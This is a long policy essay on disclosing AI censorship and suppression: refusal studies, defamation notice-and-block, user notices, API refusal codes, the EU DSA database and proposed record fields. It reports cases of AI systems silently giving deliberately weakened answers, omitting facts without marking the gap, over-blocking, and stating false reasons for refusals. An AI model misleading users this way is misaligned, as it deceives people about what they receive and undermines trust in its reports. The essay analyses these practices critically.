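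Some models refused most often when asked about people from their own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT had their highest refusal rates for Russian-born figures, and also refused very often when the request was in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. DeepSeek would not describe Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Gemini refused far more often with its default safety filters on than with the adjustable ones off, mostly when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. But the two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

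The number of refusals depends on what the second model counts as a refusal. When Gemini replied that there were two prominent men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, the second model classed this as a refusal. It sometimes did the same when a model had no information about the person. A company that reports its own refusals would also have to define what counts as one.

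Soft censorship is harder to measure, because somebody first has to decide what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based this on agreement among the models. They used another language model to record whether each description praised or accused the person in relation to each item on three lists: international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. If the same point about someone appeared in at least 80% of the models' descriptions, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as soft censorship. The English descriptions agreed in accusing 310 people from a group of developed countries of at least one crime, and GPT-4o's descriptions left out such a crime for 9% of them.

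Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out. If that pattern is real, it matters for disclosure, because a company could lower its published refusal rate by training its model to give less complete answers instead. The evidence for it is thin. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. The three models with high omission rates, Wenxiaoyan, Claude and YandexGPT, also write short answers, and the researchers did not correct for length. They warn that their mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western models. The method also misses any fact that most of the models leave out.

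A model can omit a topic even if the company never decided to suppress it. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. The models had apparently learned to do this from censored text. A record of suppression rules would not include this omission, because nobody at the company wrote a rule for it. A disclosure scheme needs outside tests to show what the answers omit, as well as company records to help identify the causes. It should not treat every gap that testers find as something the company has concealed.

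### Five cases

Soon after OpenAI launched its video generator Sora as an app on September 30, 2025, it faced demands to limit videos of both copyrighted works and real people. OpenAI at first expected copyright owners to opt out if they did not want users to generate their characters. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them more control, closer to an opt-in system. On October 16 OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request, because some users had made disrespectful ones. Other estates could make the same request.

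An estate's demand that an AI company block someone's likeness has a sender and a date, like a takedown notice to Google. But the estate cannot list the addresses of videos that nobody has made yet, so it names a person and the company decides how much to block. Blocking Martin Luther King Jr.'s face stops insulting videos, but it also stops a history teacher from reconstructing one of his speeches. A database that held only the estate's letter would omit the company's decision, which caused the over-blocking. Under an opt-in system, the company blocks material unless its owner gives permission. Owners then have no need to send demands, so a database of demands would shrink as blocking grew. The useful record would then list what the company blocks by default and whose permission it has received.

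Government rules can have the same effect. India's 2023 order to Twitter covered 50 specific tweets, and Lumen could publish it. China's rules for generative AI, as Noels and colleagues describe them, require services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbid broad classes of content, including false information that the law prohibits. A company has to work out which questions these rules cover. The government is responsible for the suppression, but it may not have made a demand about any one topic, and the most informative document is the company's internal list.

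The table applies the four questions to these cases and three others.

| Case | Who asked | Where it acts | What the user sees | Target | How far the search model fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot blocks a name after a defamation threat | A private complainant | Output filter | An error message | A person | Well for the threat, which a database could hold. Poorly for the block, which covers much more than the disputed statement |
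| A filter stops copyrighted text or a dead person's likeness | A rights holder or estate, or the company in anticipation | Filter on the prompt or the output | Usually a refusal | A work or a person | Fairly well if there is a demand, though it has no URL and the rule covers future outputs. Poorly if the company blocks by default |
| A chatbot withholds a political topic under state rules | A government | Training, a filter or both | A refusal, or an answer with gaps | A topic | Well for a specific order. Poorly for a general duty that the company interprets |
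| A model refuses a question about weapons | The company | Training and filters | Usually a refusal | A dangerous capability | Hardly at all, since there is no demand to publish |
| A partial answer leaves out details with no sign of a gap | Often unknown | Usually training or a hidden instruction | An answer that looks complete | Any of these | Only if an outside demand led to the omission |

The weapons case is the least troubling of the five, even though it fits the search model badly. The user can see the refusal, the reason is fairly obvious, and the company can publish the policy in general terms. Resemblance to a delisting is therefore a poor guide to how urgently a suppression needs disclosure. A scheme limited to the demands in the table would cover the threat, the estate's letter and the government order, but not the partial answer.

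### Volokh's notice-and-block proposal

Eugene Volokh, who found the forged court orders in Lumen, has proposed a procedure that would produce many more outside demands. *Large Libel Models?* starts from the American rule that a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI company can hardly know in advance what falsehoods its model will generate about particular people. But once someone reports a specific falsehood, the company knows about it, and a court might find actual malice if the company then refuses to act.

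*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories*, an extract from Volokh's draft published on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how a company could respond when someone complains that a chatbot has attributed an invented quotation or conviction to them. An employee searches for a source. If there is none, the company adds the assertion to a table of things the system should not output. A program then checks the model's answers against the table and deletes any match, so the company does not have to change the model itself. Volokh thinks reasonable steps of this kind should be both necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for knowing defamation.

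This is narrower than the filter on people's names because it targets the accusation rather than the person, but it is harder to build because a model can express the same accusation in many ways. Volokh concedes that the program would block some harmless mentions and miss some reworded accusations. He is not worried about users who deliberately bypass it, since they would probably know the result was unreliable.

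Each complaint would resemble a takedown notice to Google, with a sender, a date, a disputed statement and an outcome. A database like Lumen could hold the complaints if somebody found a way to avoid republishing the accusations. The procedure would probably attract the same abuse, because a company that risks liability only for ignoring complaints has a reason to grant them all. Volokh would exempt cases in which a chatbot accurately reports a credible source and the subject denies the charge, but the company has to look for the source to recognise such a case. Somebody who had already used a false copyright notice to remove the source article from Google could point to the empty search results as proof that the chatbot had invented the story.

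Legal scholars disagree about how many valid complaints there would be. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, a review that Volokh reproduced, the tort scholar John Goldberg finds most of Volokh's analysis persuasive but expects victims to have trouble proving that a false answer harmed them. Someone who learns from a friend that a chatbot produces a false accusation may not know who else has read it. Goldberg also thinks that Congress might protect AI companies, as it protected internet platforms in the 1990s, and that it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. If companies faced little liability, they would have little legal reason to accept complaints, and the database would stay small. Volokh raises the opposite concern in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, where he accepts that allowing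 any claims will lead to many more, "sound or not".

Other scholars doubt that liability should depend on notice, or that it should exist. Grimmelmann's annotated reading list, *AI and Defamation*, includes Dan Burk's argument that AI output is not meaningful enough to defame anyone. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage better design. A company might build a system that only quotes its sources, or one that declines to answer when it lacks reliable information. Such designs could prevent more false accusations than a table of complaints, but they would leave no entry for any particular person. A database of demands would therefore show less of what a system withholds as the company relied more on design.

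A Delaware case is now testing part of Volokh's theory. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of crimes including rape. He sent two notices to Google's legal department, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and is suing over 22 statements that he says the chatbots made between August 14 and October 17. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. She held that the notices could support a finding of actual malice, though Starbuck has not yet had to prove anything. In an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff lost at a later stage, in part because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false.

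The list of 22 statements also suggests how well notice-and-block might work. Four of them place Starbuck at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. If Google had blocked that claim after the first, on August 15, it might have prevented the other three. The block would not have stopped the October 17 statement that he had shot a man in the leg, which resembles none of the others. A company can use this method to stop a model from repeating an accusation, but if the model keeps inventing new ones about the same person, the company may be tempted to block the person's name entirely.

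Neither side had given the court copies of the notices, so the judge did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. The theory depends on that information. A public record of complaints would have supplied it and shown whether Google acted on them. Lawsuits will not reliably reveal such facts. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta, which Volokh describes as settled. A settlement can require a company to change its chatbot's answers without any public record of the change.

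### Recording rules and counting events

A company should publish an entry for each suppression rule and report suppression events only as counts. Each rule has an author, a date, a reason and a scope, and it can cause millions of events or none. Six entries, one for each name, would have answered most of the questions users asked about ChatGPT's blocked names in 2024. A log of every conversation that broke off would have contained what users had typed while answering almost none of those questions.

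Counts are still necessary, because a rule's wording does not show how much it suppresses. A sudden rise can show that a filter is catching more than the company intended. When a filter blocks a false accusation, the count shows how often the model still produces it. Starbuck's complaint alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the chatbot. The judge was willing to consider the figure at this early stage of the case. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh had already dismissed the chatbot's statements about its own design as worthless evidence. A filter's log would be a much better source for such numbers.

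The first of two serious objections to recording rules instead of events is that much suppression does not divide into rules. A company may fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of cautious answers, and nobody can say whether that amounts to one rule or thousands. A company that wanted to disclose little could publish a single rule against "harmful content" and put everything under it. A scheme can limit this by requiring separate entries for suppressions that differ on any of the four sorting questions, so that a government's request could not share an entry with the company's own policy. That works for filters and written instructions. For training, the company can publish the policy its examples were meant to teach, but outsiders would have to test the model to learn what it actually refuses.

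The other objection is that mistakes happen in individual suppression events. A sensible rule against instructions for making explosives may also block a question about the history of mining, and neither the text of the rule nor a monthly total would reveal the mistake. Urban and her colleagues could estimate the error rate in takedown requests only because Lumen had kept the individual requests, which they could sample. This objection is correct and calls for an exception. The company should keep a random sample of suppression events, including the prompt and any blocked text, for people who have permission to check it. The sample should be large enough to include rules that are rarely triggered, such as a block on an obscure person's name.

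The extra burden may be modest, because companies have their own reasons to keep event records. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises them to set up procedures for investigating reports of false outputs, and to log prompts, outputs and moderation actions as evidence of good faith. But a log kept for legal defence will contain what the company's lawyers expect to need. It is unlikely to include a harmless answer that a filter blocked by mistake, unless somebody complained.

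## Telling the user that an answer was withheld or changed

A published list of suppression rules does not help people who don't know that a rule has changed their answer. When Google removes search results for copyright reasons, it tells searchers at the bottom of the results page that something is missing and why. An AI company considering a similar notice first has to decide whether to tell the user at all, because without a notice it has nowhere to put a reason, a name or a link. If it does tell the user, it has to decide whether to name the exact rule or only its category, whether to say who demanded the suppression, and whether to offer an appeal or another source.

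### Notice or silence

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it chose not to tell users when one of the model's safeguards affected their answers, but it reversed that choice within two days. The safeguard applied to requests for help with building the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quoted a passage about it from the model's 319-page system card, a document published with the release that describes the model's tests and safeguards. If Fable detected AI development work, it would answer the request itself, but less well, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". If it detected possible misuse in cybersecurity or biology, it would instead pass the request to a weaker model, and the user would see this.

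According to the passage, Anthropic could weaken the answer by altering the prompt, applying a steering vector (which pushes the model's internal representation in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had therefore disclosed the rule publicly but had not told users when it affected their own answers. Developers who read the card knew that some answers might be deliberately poor, but not which ones, so they had reason to suspect any disappointing answer about training a model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret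 sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Its explanation, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), includes a serious argument for keeping safeguards invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible one can cover a narrower range of requests, so it blocks fewer harmless requests by mistake. The argument's weakness is that nobody outside the company can report the remaining mistakes. A researcher who gets a poor answer because of a false alarm will probably blame the model.

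Anthropic had already written in Claude's constitution, its January 2026 statement of the values it wants its models to hold, that Claude should be open about declining but need not always give reasons. It also said that passing off a deliberately weakened answer as a full one is dishonest. The hidden safeguard would have produced such answers, though Anthropic, not the model, would have been responsible for them.

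### Switching to another model

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2025. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on September 2, the company announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI expected the reasoning model to give more helpful answers. The announcement did not mention notifying users of the switch within the conversation.

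Users noticed the switching later that month. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify them of a switch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is a weak form of notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask. The model that answers their question may also not be the one that wrote the reply they were wondering about, since the system routes each message separately.

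In early 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some requests for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity, when its monitoring programs detected suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that a test version of the command-line tool showed a notice when this happened and that the other versions would do so within days. The rerouting therefore began before users of those other versions could see a notice.

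Fable users now get a much fuller notice. Anthropic checks requests with classifiers, which *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect forbidden tasks and harmful outputs. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when a classifier flags a request in the app, the user usually sees a notice that the model has switched. A label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer.

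According to the same page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A good notice would indicate whether the trigger was in the user's message or elsewhere. Otherwise, someone might keep rewording a harmless question when the problem is in an attached file.

### Errors, refusals and partial answers

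An error message is the least informative kind of notice. When ChatGPT gave one for blocked names, users couldn't tell whether the block was intentional. With a plain refusal, users at least know that the system has declined the request, so they don't waste time waiting for a fault to clear, but they still can't tell whether rewording the question would help. If the refusal comes with a reason, they can judge whether the rule applies to their question and object if it doesn't.

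A partial answer can be the most useful kind if it is marked as partial. If someone asks how a pesticide works and how much of it would kill a person, the system can explain the chemistry and state that it has left out the lethal dose. The user then gets the harmless part and knows what is missing. If the system left out the dose without saying so, it would be suppressing information silently.

This distinction has become more important since OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training mostly taught models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. That works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because the user's intent is unclear. With safe completions, OpenAI trains the model to give the most helpful answer the safety rules allow, which may be a general explanation without operational detail. This should reduce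 over-blocking. OpenAI also trains the model to explain its refusals, but the model may not treat a general answer as a refusal, and the user may not recognize it as one.

To measure omissions, Noels and colleagues had to estimate what a full answer would contain. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, avoided this by asking models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages, so the correct output was known. Some responses openly refused, while others failed to repeat the text but gave no sign of refusing. The researchers left the second group out of their refusal rates and analysed it separately. Their result confirms that counting open refusals misses some cases, but it does not show how often models shorten answers to real questions, because repeating a text is an unusual task and some of the failures may have been ordinary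 errors.

A disclosure scheme should require a marker whenever a rule causes the system to leave out something the user asked for. It should not require one for every simplification, because nearly all answers omit something and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on all of them. This distinction is easy to apply to an output filter, because it is clear whether the filter removed text. For a trained model, the company would have to train it to mark its own omissions and then test how reliably it does so.

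### Signals for software

Many people use AI models through other companies' products. These products send requests to the AI company's programming interface (API) and receive structured responses. Users see a notice that an answer was withheld or changed only if the product's developer displays one. The API therefore has to report suppression in a form that software can recognise.

The web already has such a signal for legal blocking. When a browser requests a page, the server returns a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. In 2016 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". Under the standard, the server should also explain who made the legal demand, which law applies, and which people and material the demand covers. A separate field can identify who is carrying out the block, which may be an internet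 provider acting on someone else's order. According to the standard, software cannot assume that every legal block will return the code, because some authorities may forbid any disclosure of their demands.

AI companies report refusals differently. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the response has the ordinary success code 200 and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Another field gives the category: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. The response also includes a short explanation for people to read. If a refusal fits none of the categories, both the category and the explanation are empty. Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent.

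OpenAI uses several fields and error codes to report that an answer was withheld or cut short. *Get a model response* lists a refusal field, which holds the model's explanation, and a "content_filter" value for incomplete responses. In an older interface, described in *Chat streaming*, the same value means that the system omitted content because a filter flagged it. Some policies have their own error codes, such as "bio_policy". One code, for blocks over a model's potentially unintended actions, such as destroying or transferring data, can come with a public explanation and a way to continue the review. *Cybersecurity checks* adds "cyber_policy", which a developer receives when OpenAI suspends access over suspicious activity.

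| Signal | What it reveals | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 451 | That the reason is legal and, if the server follows the recommendation, who made the demand and under which law | Anything the authority forbids the server to disclose |
| Anthropic's "refusal" | Usually the policy area and a short explanation | The exact rule and who asked for it |
| OpenAI's refusal field | That the model declined, with the explanation it generated | Whether that explanation is correct |
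| OpenAI's "content_filter" | That a filter stopped or removed content | The category, the rule and who asked for it |
| OpenAI's "bio_policy" and "cyber_policy" | The policy area | The exact rule and who asked for it |

None of Anthropic's five categories or the 21 error codes in OpenAI's list identifies a legal demand. If a court ordered either company to withhold something, developers would have no standard code to distinguish the order from company policy. Copying the HTTP code 451 would not fully solve this, because that code is for a page the server will not provide, whereas an AI system may provide most of an answer and withhold one sentence. A better solution is a separate field for why something was suppressed, with values for a government demand, a private legal demand and company policy. This field could accompany any answer, whether the system refused, shortened or rerouted it.

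An error code can also mislead. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's interface often refused with the words "Content Exists Risk" and classified the request as invalid, even though it was correctly formed. A developer who relied on that classification would look for a bug in their own software. GPT-5 returned an error that cited "safety reasons", but OpenAI's documentation did not list that error at the time.

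Even a well-designed signal may not reach the user. When Fable passes a request to another model through the API's automatic option, the response normally contains a block that marks the handover. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute model. Those responses name the substitute in another field, but they lack the block because no model declined those messages. A developer who checks only for the block would show the notice once and then drop it while the weaker model continued to answer.

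### Reasons that may be false

According to Dai and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, people generally prefer refusals that include explanations and alternatives over bare ones. Wester and colleagues (2024), in *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, ran two studies, one on requests that a model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that a policy forbade. Participants rated four styles of refusal: a brief one without a reason, a factual explanation, a suggestion of an alternative task, and an opinion about the request. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked the one that suggested an alternative.

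Explanations may also change behaviour. Jhaver and colleagues (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit. When moderators explained a removal, the same person's later posts were less likely to be removed. Explanations written by software worked about as well as those written by people, which is encouraging for AI companies, since they could not have an employee explain each refusal. But this was an observational study of people who had broken a community's rules in public, whereas a chatbot user whose question is wrongly blocked by a filter has no behaviour to correct.

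People who prefer explanations may still be unable to recognise a false one. Dai and colleagues give examples of reasons that are probably false. GPT models sometimes cited copyright when they refused to repeat Wikipedia text, although Wikipedia's licences permit copying with attribution. At other times they cited the cut-off date of their training data but repeated other recent material, or cited the text's length but sometimes still refused when it was shortened. As with ChatGPT's reply about David Mayer, the model's stated reason may not be the real cause. A user who receives a polite, specific but false reason may be worse off than one who receives none, because they will stop looking for the real one.

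The software that applied the rule should therefore write the notice, using the company's record of that rule. This is straightforward for a filter or a rerouting program. When the refusal comes from training, the software may be unable to identify the cause, and the notice should state only that the model declined and that any reason the model gives is its own account.

A reason taken from the company's record can still be incomplete. Anthropic's developer documentation says that its commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models, and gives this as the basis for the AI development category. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on June 11, presents the same safeguard as a way to avoid speeding up other developers who may not take equivalent precautions. Both reasons may be genuine, but a user who sees only one would judge the rule differently. A notice can't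 establish a company's motives, so it should identify the rule and link to a page where the company gives all its reasons.

Some reasons for withholding an answer have no code. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists among its goals protecting OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm". A model might therefore withhold something partly because it would embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit. A user could reasonably accept a refusal that prevents a poisoning but object to one that prevents bad publicity, and OpenAI's interface has no value that distinguishes them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the document also contains public commitments about training and deployment, so a promise to label this kind of suppression would fit there.

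### Who asked and how to object

The notice can usually link to the full published rule when the request involves a copyrighted song or a political topic, but for a safety rule it should normally give only the category. Either way, it should include a reference number for the rule, so that users can compare numbers and see whether the same rule applied to them. Nobody could establish this for the names ChatGPT blocked.

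The notice should name a government body that demands suppression, because the public can hold that body to account. Like Lumen, it should also name a company that makes a copyright claim. Private individuals need different treatment, because a chatbot that answered a question about someone by announcing their privacy complaint would draw attention to the matter they wanted forgotten. Google avoids this by showing a uniform notice on searches for people's names, whether or not Google has removed anything.

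An appeal for users is easier to arrange in an AI system than in search, because only the site owner can file a counter-notice against a copyright removal. A chatbot user knows what they asked and can explain why it was harmless. Anthropic invites Fable users to report mistaken blocks through a feedback button, and people doing defensive security work can apply for a verification programme that covers its Opus models. OpenAI tells developers to contact support if they think its cybersecurity checks have wrongly limited their access and they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

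Mistaken refusals can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those in the biology and AI development categories, to discourage large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It says these categories have the fewest false alarms. That is a reasonable basis for the policy, but a user who pays for a mistaken refusal has a stronger claim to a proper appeal, which a feedback button does not provide.

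The people a rule is about also need a way to object, even if they never use the chatbot. ChatGPT was blocking Jonathan Turley's name, for example, but he could not have learned this from a notice in someone else's conversation. The page behind the reference number should therefore accept complaints from anyone. When the company cannot restore an answer, it can often suggest another source, such as the publisher of a copyrighted text or the public file of a court case. If the answer involves a dangerous capability, the company should suggest only a safe alternative.

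### Two model notices

The legal-demand notice below is for a government order that the company is free to disclose. If the law prevents the company from naming the authority, it should replace the notice's second sentence with a statement that it is not allowed to describe the order.

> We have left out part of this answer because of a government order. On [date], [authority] ordered us to withhold material about [topic] from users in [country] under [law]. The order does not affect the rest of the answer. You can read the order and our rule (G-147) at [link]. If you think we have withheld more than the order requires, you can ask for a review at [link].

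For a safety rule, the notice assumes that a classifier has flagged a request and that a less capable model has answered it.

> [Model B] wrote this answer instead of [Model A], which you selected. An automated check flagged an attached file as possible preparation for a cyberattack. The check applies our own safety rule, C-32, which no government or other outside party asked for. It sometimes flags legitimate security work. You can remove the file and try again, report a mistake at [link], or apply for verified access at [link]. [Model B] will keep answering in this conversation until you switch back.

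## What a record of suppressions should contain and who should see it

A reference number in a notice helps only if it leads to an entry that explains the rule. Lumen's fields describe demands sent to companies, so they have no place for a rule that a company wrote on its own initiative or for the part of an AI system that applies it. A public record run by the EU comes closer because it also covers decisions companies make under their own policies.

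### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires a company that hosts users' content to send a user a "statement of reasons" whenever it removes or restricts something they posted. Online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, must also send a copy without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission set up in September 2023 and anyone can search. Whether these duties cover chatbots is a separate legal question.

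In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements in the database from 367 platforms over the previous six months, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion by November 16. Much of this has little to do with speech. Google Shopping's product delistings alone number hundreds of millions a month, according to the data site *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*. An AI company that published every suppression event would likewise bury the interesting ones, which is another reason to publish an entry for each rule instead.

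The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists everything a statement can contain. The platform must enter the kind of restriction, which may be as mild as a demotion or a label, and the facts it relied on. It must state whether the content was illegal or only broke the platform's terms, and explain why. It also picks a category from a fixed list and gives the countries affected, the start date, the source of any complaint, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

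Two of these fields would need to change for AI. The source field has four values: a notice under the DSA's complaint procedure, a notice from a "trusted flagger" (an organisation officially recognised as an expert on illegal content), another type of notification, and the platform's own initiative. None of these values is specific to government or court orders, so a reader can identify such an order only if the platform fills in an optional field naming the source. The country field accepts only members of the European Economic Area, so a reader cannot tell whether a platform removed a post worldwide.

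The public copy also leaves out the content itself and the ways to appeal, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as relevant only to the person who receives the statement. The Commission removes statements from the search page after 180 days. That would be far too soon for a record of a suppression rule, because the rule can stay in force for years.

### What platforms write in their statements

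Most statements are vague about the rule that the user broke. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) estimated that more than 99.8% cite the platform's own terms rather than a law, a figure reported in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026). The later paper examined whether the Commission's 17 categories suit such terms. Fourteen name a type of harm, such as scams or self-harm, and three are catch-alls. The most used catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has its own keywords for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with the harm categories. A platform can therefore often choose between two accurate labels, and the vaguer one is safer for the platform.

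Ranucci and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 large services into the categories. It used that catch-all for 21% of its labels, although it had no legal risk to avoid. The model agreed poorly with a human annotator, especially on this category, so the overlap in the published list is much better evidence. The researchers suggest that the list itself causes some of the vagueness, because platforms have many rules, such as those on verifying sellers, that don't fit in a list of harms. They propose a compulsory field for the kind of rule: harm-based, commercial, procedural or about eligibility.

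Brandes read 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for facts. Another admitted that its team did not know when the user had posted the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the form would go through. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. But the examples show that companies can fill in a compulsory field without giving the required information.

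Some platforms' statements also contradict their own transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held about 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions in response to complaints of illegal content, but the database held none. X's median delay between a decision and its statement was 31 days. Facebook's and Instagram's reports roughly matched the database on own-initiative actions, so it is possible for platforms to keep the two consistent.

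Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Big data, small answers* that the database fails to meet its objectives, partly because its design leaves out data that outsiders need. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements, is more favourable and finds that researchers and civil society groups can use the database despite its shortcomings. Trujillo and colleagues' work supports both views. The data were unreliable, but outsiders could discover this because the platforms had to publish two records of the same activity.

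### Fields for an AI record

Brandes proposes that the record of a decision should answer a question if, without the answer, a reader could no longer explain the decision, tell how far it reaches, repeat it or challenge it. The DSA form fully covers only four of Brandes's ten questions. It has no field for why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

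The following fields for an AI suppression rule combine Lumen's and the DSA's and fill most of these gaps.

| Field | What the company enters | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | A permanent number, with the text of every earlier version | Whether the company widened or narrowed the rule |
| Origin | A government, a private complainant or the company, with a copy of any demand | Who gains from the rule, and whether the demand is genuine |
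| Ground | The exact law or policy clause, and why it applies here | Whether that law or policy really covers the material |
| Target | The person, work, topic or capability | Whether the company treats similar targets alike |
| Breadth | What the rule catches, how it finds a match, and known side effects | Over-blocking |
| Location | Training, system prompt, input filter, output filter or rerouting | How to test the rule, and whether the company could count its effects |
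| What the user sees | A notice, a refusal, an error or nothing | Whether the suppression is silent |
| Products and countries | Each product and country where the rule applies | Whether one country's law affects users elsewhere |
| Dates | Demand, decision, start, next review and end, and when the company wrote the entry | Whether the rule has outlived its reason |
| Decision | The role of the person or program that decided, and the evidence they used | Whether anybody examined the demand |
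| Limits | What the entry does not establish, and what would end the rule | Whether others are reading too much into the block |
| Outcome and review | Granted, partly granted or refused, with later complaints and corrections | Whether the company finds and fixes its mistakes |
| Challenge | Where to object, and on what grounds | Whether an affected person has any remedy |

A company should not be able to give "violates our terms" as its only ground for a suppression. If it needs an "other" category, it should have to add a sentence of explanation, and that category should not share keywords with any other. Entries for demands the company refused would leave most of the fields about the rule blank.

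The company should write the entry when the rule takes effect. Brandes borrows this principle from American administrative law, under which courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and are suspicious of reasons it gives later. The entry's review date would help with ageing rules like ChatGPT's name filter.

The limits field prevents a common misreading. If a company blocks the claim that someone committed fraud, readers may take the entry as proof that the claim was false, or as a hint that it was true, even though the company may not have determined whether it was true.

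### An invented entry for a blocked name

In this example, a private individual with the made-up name Jordan Sample complains that a chatbot gives out their home address. The right-hand column shows what the public would see.

| Field | Full entry | Public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number and version | P-318, version 2 | Same |
| Origin | Jordan Sample, by web form, with the request attached | "A private individual" |
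| Ground | Article 17 of the GDPR, because the chatbot gave users Sample's home address | Same, without the name |
| Target | The name "Jordan Sample" | "A person's name" |
| Breadth | Version 1 blocked the name in every answer, including answers about other people who share it. Version 2 blocks it only next to an address or telephone number | Same, without the name |
| Location | Output filter that looks for the name in three spellings | "Output filter, exact match" |
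| What the user sees | A general privacy notice that names nobody | Same |
| Products and countries | Chat app and API, all countries | Same |
| Dates | Request March 3, 2026. Decision, version 1 and first entry March 9. Version 2 April 20. Next review March 9, 2027. No end date | Same |
| Decision | A privacy officer, who ran 20 test prompts and found the address in six answers | Same |
| Limits | The model may still contain the address. The company has not judged whether any web page that shows it is unlawful. The rule ends if a new model passes the same test | Same |
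| Outcome and review | Granted. Narrowed after a novelist called Jordan Sample complained on April 2 | "Granted, then narrowed after a complaint" |
| Challenge | A form that anyone can use. The company replies within 14 days | Same |

Even in the public copy, readers could see that version 1 blocked much more than an address, and they could ask why a request under EU law changes answers in every country. But the novelist could not find this entry by searching for their own name, because the public copy leaves the name out. The company would need a private lookup where people prove who they are and learn which rules mention their name.

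### The Grok instruction

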